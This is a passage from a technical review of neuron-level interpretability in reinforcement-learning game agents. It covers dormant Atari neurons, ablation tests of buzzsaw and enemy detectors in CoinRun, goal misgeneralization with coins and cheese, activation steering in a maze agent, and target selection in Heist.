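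Norton tested the explanation by subtracting the average Pong screen from every screen. With the same random filters, the number of neurons active on at least 1% of screens rose from 3–6 to 59–63. All the agents reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained filters on the original screens. Without the subtraction, no agent with random filters had reached that score in 50 million steps. In Breakout, the subtraction left more neurons active but did not clearly improve the scores.

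So a handful of active neurons in Pong is not evidence that the agent has reduced the game to its essential variables. We also can't conclude from a count of 60 that an agent uses 60 neurons, because Norton did not ablate the neurons in these new Pong agents.

### Dormant neurons in trained networks

Inactive neurons also appear when training changes every layer. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) calls a neuron dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a threshold. In DQN agents for Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and neurons that became dormant usually stayed that way.

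Dormant neurons seem to accumulate mainly because the training targets keep changing, since DQN computes them from its own changing predictions. Dormant neurons also accumulated in an image classifier when the researchers repeatedly shuffled its labels, but not when the labels stayed fixed. They still accumulated in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, but there were fewer when the researchers also fixed the targets.

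Removing dormant neurons during training did not harm the agents' scores, but that experiment used a threshold of zero, which covers only neurons with no activation at all on the sampled frames. A researcher can apparently leave those neurons unlabelled. At the threshold of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used in most later experiments, a neuron also counts as dormant if it is active in one frame out of a hundred, at ten times the layer's average, which could be true of a detector for a rare emergency.

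Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, show that activation-based counts also mislead in newer network designs, where a low activation doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron has stopped learning. They instead measure the size of each neuron's training signal, which better indicates which neurons can still learn. However, a neuron that has finished learning may have a weak signal and still matter to the policy.

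### Recent attempts at labels

Recent work on Atari agents has counted neurons more often than it has labelled them. *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025) comes closer to labelling them. It studies a network that receives a possible action along with the state of a simplified Breakout. The network's hidden activations tend to be largest when the action is correct, such as moving right to catch the ball, and different neurons favour different actions. The paper suggests that some neurons may specialise, but it illustrates this with selected situations rather than testing a label for each neuron.

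Neuron labels are easier to test when the network receives exact quantities instead of pixels. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a Lunar Lander agent that receives the craft's position, speed and angle as numbers. One neuron matches the condition that both legs touch the ground, and another matches a low position on the left.

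Atari games also have exact quantities, stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the console in software that reproduces the memory and screen exactly for 64 games and can estimate how each pixel depends on the stored values. They argue that work on Atari agents, including the Model Zoo, has lacked a known mechanism to check explanations against. Their software provides one for how memory determines the screen, but not for how an agent's network turns the screen into an action, so a label such as "submarine detector" still needs its own tests.

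## The CoinRun agent: object detectors in one layer

Most labels for Atari neurons are based on what activates them. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) labelled features in one convolutional layer of an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun, and also tested two of the labels. They changed the weights to block those two features from reaching later layers, then counted how often the agent died from the hazards named in the labels.

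### The game and the network

A CoinRun level runs from left to right and ends with a coin. On the way, the player's character has to avoid stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom. It can walk past boxes or land on them. A program assembles every level at random from these pieces, so an agent that has only memorised routes fails on new levels.

The agent receives a single frame of 64×64 pixels and has no memory of earlier ones, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner of each frame to show the figure's velocity. The first is black when the figure moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed, with shades of grey in between. The second shows vertical speed in the same way. The figure always stays in the centre of the frame.

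The agent's only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value output estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the correct value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90% of the bonus. Hilton and colleagues trained the agent for around 2 billion steps with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together.

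| Layer | Neurons | Filter width | Receptive field | What the features seem to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 16 | 7 | 7×7 | Colour patterns |
| 2a | 32 | 5 | 16×16 | Colour patterns |
| 2b | 32 | 5 | 24×24 | Objects and pieces of terrain |
| 3a | 32 | 5 | 42×42 | Mixtures of objects |
| 4a | 32 | 5 | 78×78 | Mixtures of objects |

Pooling with a stride of 2 follows every convolutional layer except 2a, and by layer 4a the receptive field is wider than the frame. The convolutional layers are followed by two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 neurons, then ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the actions (three of which do nothing).

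Hilton and colleagues found features much harder to name in the other layers than in layer 2b. CoinRun contains only a handful of small drawings, so the early layers can identify them by memorised arrangements of coloured pixels. Such an arrangement may be an arbitrary part of a saw that has no name and appears on nothing else in the game. An activation in layer 2b covers enough of the frame to include a whole object. The later layers combine objects in ways the researchers could not decipher.

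The network's design also helped. The researchers modified the IMPALA agent's larger network to make it easier to interpret. They removed the connections that let information skip layers, and replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a block of four, with a version that combines all four. Using five convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to matter most. In the deeper network, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones. Other game agents may therefore have similar detectors that aren't all in one layer.

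### From attributions to labels

To find the features in layer 2b, Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames at long intervals from the agent's play. For each frame, they calculated how much every activation in the layer contributed to the value output.

A simple way to do this is to multiply each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the value changes with a small change in that activation. This fails when an effect levels off. Suppose the value rises by 0.04 for each unit of a coin neuron's activation, but only up to an activation of 2. At an activation of 5 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the value to the neuron, although the neuron has raised it by 0.08.

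Integrated gradients solve this problem by following the activations all the way up from zero. Let A(x) be the activations of layer 2b for frame x, and let F be everything the network does after that layer, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. As α runs from 0 to 1, all the activations grow together from zero to their real sizes, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. The researchers approximated it with ten steps, from α = 0.1 to α = 1. In the example above, the exact integral gives the neuron its full 0.08.

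The method produces one number for every position in every channel. These numbers add up to V(x) − F(0), the whole difference between the actual value and the value at zero activation. A positive number marks something that raises the value, such as a visible coin, and a negative number marks something that lowers it.

The next step reduces the 32 channels to a shorter list of features. The researchers arranged the attributions in a matrix M, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, such that

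M ≈ WH

Each row of H describes one feature as a set of weights on the 32 channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. The researchers chose the number of features. Because the method can't handle negative entries, they split the attributions into positive and negative parts and stacked them as separate rows.

Almost all of each feature's weight fell on a single channel, although a feature could have blended all 32. The factorisation therefore mostly selected the most important neurons, so the CoinRun results are relevant to single neurons even though Hilton and colleagues write about directions in activation space.

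For comparison, they also factorised the activations themselves. The first four features were a short wall, the speed squares or the left edge of the screen, a long wall, and the left end of a platform. Factorising the attributions into four features gave buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and either the agent or an enemy moving right. Activations show what a neuron responds to, while attributions also reflect whether that response affects the value.

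Finally, the researchers found the frames and positions where each feature was most active, cut out those patches and labeled the feature by hand. To keep the patches varied, they took only a few from any one position. In a set of 16 activation-based features, most of the labels name bits of terrain, such as a step or the corner of a box. Two labels occur twice, and four contain an "or". Since each feature is close to one neuron, the set covers about half of the layer.

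One of these labels is "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Every top patch for this feature contains a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responds to platforms without saws. If a platform activates the feature and a saw increases the activation slightly, the strongest examples will all contain saws. Someone who looked only at the patches would have chosen a much narrower label.

### Coins on the right, speed in the corner

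The top patches can also miss a second meaning that occurs in only one part of the screen. Hilton and colleagues therefore found the frame that activated the feature most strongly at each position, then laid out the patches from those frames in the same positions on a single picture.

For the coin feature, the left half of this picture is mostly blank, because the figure is in the centre and the coin is always to its right. The exception is the top left corner, which contains white squares. The coin feature is also strongly active when the first speed square is white, which means the figure is moving right at full speed.

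Coins and speed squares never occur in the same place, so the fully connected layers can distinguish them by position. The label "coin detector" is therefore correct only for the part of the screen where coins appear.

Some objects also activate the wrong features. Hilton and colleagues searched for steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the value output had implied. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay next to a wall, and the network treated it as a coin. In another, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the figure, crouching in grey-blue clothes against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

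These errors suggest that the detectors depend on a few pixels of the right colours, and so do the attributions. In one frame the researchers chose as an illustration, ten combinations of position and feature, out of well over a thousand, accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution.

### Making the agent blind to a feature

The patches and attributions support the labels, but a person chose their wording, and attributions can mislead. Hilton and colleagues checked two of the labels by editing the network. If a feature detects buzzsaws and the agent relies on it, removing the feature should make the agent run into more buzzsaws but otherwise play as before.

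Let a be the list of 32 activations at one position and v the direction of the feature. To remove the feature, we subtract the multiple of v that leaves a remainder at right angles to v. If that multiple is t, then v · (a − tv) = 0, which gives t = (v · a)/‖v‖². The remainder is

Pa = a − v(v · a)/‖v‖², with P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. P is called a projection matrix.

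For example, a layer with three channels might have a feature v = (0, 2, 1) and activations a = (5, 4, 7). Then v · a = 8 + 7 = 15 and ‖v‖² = 4 + 1 = 5, so t = 15/5 = 3. Subtracting 3v = (0, 6, 3) from a leaves (5, −2, 4), which contains none of the feature because v · (5, −2, 4) = −4 + 4 = 0. However, its second entry is negative, and the layer itself would never produce a negative number. If the feature were the second channel alone, v = (0, 1, 0), the result would be (5, 0, 7), the same as ordinary ablation of that neuron. The CoinRun features were close to this simpler case.

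The researchers built the projection into the weights. Each of the 25 cells in the next layer's 5×5 filters has a 32×32 matrix K of weights from input channels to output channels, which contributes Kᵀa to the outputs. Replacing K with PK changes this contribution to (PK)ᵀa = Kᵀ(Pa), because P is symmetric. The edited network therefore computes what the original would compute from activations without the feature. The pooling step between the two layers makes little difference when the feature is nearly a single channel, because it works on each channel separately.

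Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels it failed, according to what killed it.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
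| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left deaths from other causes almost unchanged. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies made deaths from those enemies 29 times as common. It also increased the number of levels in which a right-moving enemy killed the agent from 12 to 97. Enemies can turn around, so some of these may have been moving left when the agent failed to react. The feature may also respond slightly to right-moving enemies.

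This is much stronger evidence than the Atari studies offered for their labels, because the researchers predicted a specific failure from each label and the failures occurred. A feature that responded to buzzsaws without affecting the agent's actions would not have produced this result. It also shows that features selected for their effect on the value output affect the policy, which shares the same convolutional layers.

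The edited agent could still avoid many buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it died from them in 32.20% of levels. If that figure represents complete blindness, the edit made the agent about 39% blind to buzzsaws ((12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37)). Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered.

The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One may be the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature in the same layer. Neurons that mainly do something else may also each carry a little information about saws, which a projection can't remove without removing other information too. The label "buzzsaw detector" can be accurate even if the neuron is only one of several.

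### The diversity hypothesis

Layer 2b identifies objects and their positions, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. Hilton and colleagues thought these two facts were connected. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level.

The "only then" part assumes that a feature has to be general for people to understand it. If the same few situations recur, a network can do well by memorising them and gains nothing from a general detector. The researchers expected the other half of the hypothesis to hold often but not always, because variety can't produce a detector for something irrelevant to the task. In CoinRun, the drawings and the rules of the game hardly vary, which would explain why the features before and after layer 2b are so hard to name.

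To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each size. Two researchers then independently scored eight features per agent without being told the number of levels. They looked at whether a feature kept responding to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. For each size, the table gives the average success rate of the two agents and the average of the four scores.

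| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. For the agent trained on 100 levels, the value output rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps were left. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

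The two measures clearly rise together overall, but not between 100 and 1,000 training levels, where the agents became better at new levels while their features became no easier to interpret. The interpretability scores are also noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

Hilton and colleagues also noted that a smooth value curve could reveal to the raters that an agent had trained on few levels, and that they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which can make a trend look stronger than it is. They called the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

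Another problem is that the scoring rule counts features as less interpretable if they use background objects to predict the value. An agent that has memorised 100 levels may well have a neuron that responds only to one particular background object. A person could easily name that object, but the neuron would still get a low score. So the experiment partly measures whether the features make sense for playing CoinRun in general, and agents that fail on new levels are bound to do worse on that measure.

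### Why artificial images failed

Hilton and colleagues also tried feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate a neuron and had given mixed results for Atari agents. For CoinRun, it produced sensible images only for the first layer. For later layers, the images were featureless clouds of colour.

They tried many remedies, but none made a noticeable difference. They shifted the image by larger and smaller amounts between optimisation steps, penalised the extreme colours that kept appearing, and optimised for whole features instead of single neurons. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated drawings in place of the usual ones, and with two kinds of noise added to the frames.

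Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little vision, so a filter that relies on a few pixels works well on real frames. But optimisation can produce any image, and most images look nothing like a CoinRun frame. On those images, the same filter may respond strongly to patterns unrelated to coins. In that case, real frames are a better guide to the neuron's function than images made to activate it.

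Two findings complicate the diversity hypothesis. The object features in layer 2b were interpretable from real frames, yet optimisation failed for them too, perhaps because the gradients pass through the less varied earlier layers. Adding visual variety also did not help. The researchers concluded that variety may matter only when the task forces the network to deal with it, since an agent can keep relying on shortcuts that still work.

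*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, studies a CoinRun agent with memory. The researchers trained a second network to simulate the game, then searched for stretches of simulated play that activated chosen neurons in the agent's memory. Most single neurons remained hard to interpret, but combinations of neurons looked more meaningful. Replacing the activity for buzzsaws with the activity for boxes made the agent jump onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft gives no numbers for this, and its neurons are not convolutional, but the result agrees with the editing test.

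### The coin and the wall

CoinRun randomises most of each level, but in training the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. If the diversity hypothesis is correct, this training does little to make the network distinguish the coin from the wall.

Hilton and colleagues had seen signs of such a problem in their attributions. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the next. Their best guess was that when objects are correlated, the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same as long as the coin and the wall always appear together.

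In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary levels, then moved the coin from the wall at the end of the level to random places. The agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Across 950 frames from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value output, which was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere.

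The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, although the value was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the value function had learned to favour the wall. An attribution for the value output can therefore be a poor guide to what the policy uses, which is another reason the editing test matters.

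These were new agents, trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun. But the team also ran the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it too ignored coins that were not in its way. In frames with moved coins, the team found several features that contained coins, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none that responded to coins in all surroundings.

That comparison has some weaknesses. The coin's position was not the only change, because the new frames also lacked the speed squares that the published agent had trained with. The team also reran the factorisation on the new frames, which may have selected different neurons. The original coin neuron could still have responded to coins without being among the most important features. Even so, the coin label has less support than the buzzsaw label, because Hilton and colleagues never tested the effect of removing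 the coin feature.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could later collect them anywhere. Both findings are expected under the diversity hypothesis, but they concern behaviour, which could change without the agent developing a cleaner coin detector. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes the question of whether the methods of Hilton and colleagues could predict the agent's mistaken goal in advance. That would require detecting, from ordinary levels alone, that the coin feature matters less than its label suggests.

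### Other tests of the hypothesis

Variety between levels may not be enough if the important event always looks the same. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained convolutional networks on data from almost 10,000 games of CoinRun to predict the reward from two successive frames. The networks had to recognise the moment when the figure reaches the coin, though they were not policies. On similar data, the mean squared error was 0.046 for one network and 0.038 for another, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

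Filan then edited 16 pairs of frames so that the figure jumped up to a coin above it. The correct reward was 10, but the two networks predicted 0.15 and 0.3 on average. For frames of random pixels, they predicted between 7 and 71 on average. Evidently they had not learned a general rule for when the figure touches the coin.

Filan also trained probes to estimate the distance between the figure and the coin. On frames where the two were close together, the best layer reduced the error by only about half compared with guessing the average. The probes first averaged each channel over the whole frame, which discards most information about position, so they could have missed a distance that the network stores in its maps. The edited frames don't have this weakness, but they don't refute the diversity hypothesis either, because the agent probably reached the coin in much the same way in most of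 the games.

Research on much simpler networks supports the idea that the amount of data determines what a network stores. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes small artificial models that store individual training examples when they have little data and general features when they have more. According to a follow-up note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the models memorised when given up to about 1,000 examples and learned general features above about 10,000, but the researchers could not tell what the models were doing in between. The CoinRun scores also rise mostly between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. The similar numbers are probably a coincidence, since a CoinRun level contains many frames. Still, both sets of results include a middle range where a network is no longer only memorising but its features are still hard to interpret.

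Training on unlimited levels does not guarantee a separate neuron for each object either. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the reduced CoinRun network learned the key-collecting game Heist from unlimited levels, but its later convolutional layers used the same channels for different targets.

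## Two maze agents: separate channels for one goal, shared channels for several

Hilton and colleagues never removed the coin feature from the CoinRun agent, so it remains unclear how much the agent relied on it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents for a simpler game, Maze, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the corresponding label, "cheese", much more directly in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They found eleven channels that track the cheese in one of these agents, and steered the mouse by changing a single activation. Researchers at the University of Cape Town looked for similar channels in Heist, a related game with several things to collect, and found that the objects seemed to share them.

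### Training with the cheese in one corner

The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the game surrounds the smaller ones with wall to fill a 25×25 grid. The agent has no memory and receives the whole grid as a 64×64-pixel image. No maze contains a loop, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, and the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching it.

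When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner and occasionally ends up at neither. Mini and colleagues studied this choice at the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of cases. The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line.

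The straight-line distance to the cheese shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues take its influence as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visibly close. The evidence for this is weak, because the straight-line distance and the number of steps are strongly correlated (0.886), and the model still predicts 81.7% of outcomes correctly without the straight-line distance. Still, the mouse's choice clearly depends on where the cheese is, so the network has to represent that position somewhere.

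### Eleven channels chosen by eye

The agent uses the full IMPALA network, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. Unlike the reduced CoinRun network, it has skip connections, which add the input of each pair of convolutions to their output. Mini and colleagues looked at the result of one of these additions about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels with a 16×16 map each, or 32,768 activations. These activations can be negative because the network has not yet replaced negative values with zero. The maze grid is 25 squares wide, so each activation corresponds to an area about one and a half squares wide.

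The team recorded these activations for the same maze with and without cheese, then looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55's activations were positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese in a maze editor, the positive spot moved with it. They checked the other channels the same way and found ten more that visibly tracked the cheese.

This is a better basis for a label than a set of top patches, because only the cheese moves. However, the team had no numerical threshold for "tracks the cheese", so someone else might have counted eight channels or fifteen. It would also be easy to overlook a channel that represents the cheese only in combination with others.

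Setting channel 55 to zero made the mouse slightly but consistently less likely to pursue the cheese in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect. We would expect a small effect if ten other channels carry much the same information.

### Swapping activations between mazes

If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, their activations should be interchangeable between two mazes that have different walls but the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this by replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. The replacement values were realistic, but their combination with the other 117 channels was artificial.

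Across 200 mazes, replacing the activations with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the action changed in 11% of cases.

The gap between the two figures supports the label, but neither figure is easy to interpret alone. Moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the best action either, since two positions can lie along the same branch of the maze. Without knowing how often it would, we can't say whether 40% is close to the maximum. The 11% means the channels also carry something else that affects behaviour. Nearby walls are a plausible candidate, because each activation depends on a patch of the maze, not just the square with the cheese.

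A second version of the test gave weaker results. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and repeated the test with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels have a larger effect when the cheese is in a different place, as the label predicts. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place (0.88 out of 1.26), and that remainder is larger than the effect of the random channels. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. They suggest they may have picked channels that strongly influence actions in general. They also note that many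 tiny changes and a few decisive ones can produce the same average. The agent has little to decide at most squares in a corridor, so the test at decision squares seems more informative. Together, the tests support "mainly the position of the cheese" as a label for the group, but they don't test any of the eleven channels separately.

### Steering with one activation

The team then made up a cheese position instead of copying one. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations at this point in the network unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching the edited activation. At other times it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

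To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated how probable each step of the direct route to that square was. For a route of t steps, the score is

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_t)^(1/t)

where p₁ is the probability that the agent takes the correct first step, p₂ the correct second step, and so on. The root turns the product into a typical probability per step, so that long and short routes are comparable. A route of two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of √0.36 = 0.6.

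In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. These scores are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

Steering worked best near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. With edits to seven of the channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on that route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. The edits raised the score at every distance, so the mouse responded even to distant targets, but its tendency to go to the corner was usually stronger.

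Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese, outside the eleven channels. That is likely, since they chose the channels by eye. But real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel, while the edits changed one activation per channel by an amount chosen by hand. The edits may therefore have worked less well partly because they only roughly reproduced the activations that real cheese causes in those eleven channels.

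### From pixels to cheese, and from cheese to directions

The cheese channels lie in the middle of the network, and other work on Maze agents gives some idea of what the layers before and after them respond to. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) found that the first layer's activation maps respond to walls, paths and corners. No channel there stood out as responding specifically to the mouse or the cheese. In a later convolutional layer, some channels were active around the mouse, but none responded only to the cheese.

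The first layer does distinguish the cheese, however. Each position in that layer has 64 activations, one per channel, and Trim and Grayston grouped the positions with similar activations. They could relate the groups to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. So in the first layer, the cheese corresponds to a combination of activations across channels, and individual channels that track it appear only in later layers. When Trim and Grayston applied the same method to the layer with channel 55, they could not interpret the groups, even though channel 55 itself is easy to interpret.

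A later project found channels in the last convolutional layer that signal a direction. It compared two mazes that differed by one piece of wall, which made the route to the cheese go up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121, summed over its map, were high when the mouse had to go up. Channel 73 did the same for right, and others signalled down, left or a mixture such as "down or left". The project listed ten such channels but checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

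For channel 73, the comparison used 25×25 mazes in which the mouse stood at the decision square and the channel's sum was above 30. When the cheese was in the top-right area, as in training, the mouse went right in 98% of these mazes, and whenever it did, the cheese was also to the right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of the mazes, but the cheese was to the right in only 33%. In training, "the cheese is to the right" and "go right" would have described this channel equally well, but only "go right" still described it when the cheese was elsewhere.

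Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that the signal affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where "up" is seldom useful, the edited agent found the cheese 52% of the time and the original 40%. Channel 121 is often close to zero, so zero was a realistic value to test. It would not have been realistic for another channel in the same layer, whose sum was always between about 20 and 55.

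These results suggest how the agent can pursue the wrong target even though eleven channels track the cheese correctly. Somewhere between the middle of the network and its last convolutional layer, the cheese's position competes with a tendency to head for the corner, and the direction channels encode the result. Nobody has yet traced the weights that connect the cheese channels to the direction channels.

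### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as part of the network's representation of a goal, and an earlier account of the project described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. CatGoddess, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, asked why they didn't say that the channel encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change what the agent believes about the maze but leave its goal the same.

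Grietzer replied that each channel seems to start a slightly different computation that favours the cheese under slightly different conditions, so the channels are not interchangeable representations of one position. Some evidence supports this. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Another member of the team replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese, so changing the supposed position of the cheese also changes the motivation. On this view, any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations that don't individually look like motivation.

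CatGoddess accepted that motivation must consist of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, because such an agent could make complicated plans and its response to a false belief would be hard to predict. CatGoddess thought editing the agent's values might be more reliable, if it had a separable part that could be called values. The team agreed with the point about beliefs and said that control was not its main interest.

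Neither resampling nor steering can settle this, since both readings predict that the mouse will go wherever the channels place the cheese. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues is more relevant. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in a given maze, when the mouse was at its starting square:

v = A(maze with cheese) − A(maze without cheese)

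They then subtracted v from the layer's activations at every step. At the starting square, this removes the effect of the cheese exactly, by arithmetic. At other squares it may not, because the mouse has moved and the activations have changed. Across 100 mazes, subtracting v made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding v instead had no noticeable effect.

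A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction weakened a general desire for cheese, the position shouldn't matter. In many mazes, the edited agent also behaved exactly as if the cheese were not there, although in a few it did not. Both observations support the belief reading, at least for this layer as a whole. "Position of the cheese" is therefore a safer label for channel 55 than "goal", which fits only the channel together with the later layers that turn the position into a direction.

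### Heist: three keys and a gem

Maze has only one target, so its agent never has to tell targets apart. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes Heist as a game in which a gem lies behind a sequence of blue, green and red locks, and each lock opens only with a key of the same colour. Some levels have fewer locks or none.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town about an agent for this game. The agent uses the reduced network that Hilton and colleagues designed for CoinRun, which has five convolutional layers instead of 15. It trained for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels, because the small network failed to learn the game from a few hundred fixed ones. By the end of training, it collected the gem almost every time.

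To find out how the agent chooses its next target, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks and placed one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could go straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. It had learned the training order of blue, green, red and gem, and still followed it even though it no longer needed the keys.

### One route, four objects

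To find out how the network tells the objects apart, the researchers used a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step along a single route, they ran the network on four versions of the frame, which differed only in whether the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. They averaged each channel's activations over its whole activation map and plotted the average along the route.

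The same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels, rather than some channels responding to the gem and others to the blue key. Each channel's four curves, one per object, rose and fell together, one above another. The average correlation between the curves for different objects was 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a. The researchers concluded that these layers represent the target's identity by how strongly shared channels respond.

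The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Most of the frame is the same in all four versions, so most of what a channel responds to is too. Suppose a channel's average is 2, 3 and 4 at three successive steps because of the walls and the mouse, and the gem adds 1 to each. The curve for the gem is then 3, 4 and 5, which correlates perfectly with the curve for every other object, even though the gem is the only object the channel responds to. Correlation ignores constant differences in height, which here contain the information about the object. The better evidence is that individual channels had visibly different levels for several objects.

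### Adding a constant to a whole layer

If the level of activation determines the target, raising or lowering it should change the target. The researchers added the same constant to every activation in a layer and ran the agent in the cross-shaped maze.

| Layer | Constant added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4a | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
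| 2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12.2% |

Surprisingly, such a blunt edit changes the agent's target, yet the agent can still find its way. In layer 1a, the best constant sent the agent to the gem in 50% of trials, far more often than in any later layer compared in the summary. With extreme constants, the agent more often collected nothing.

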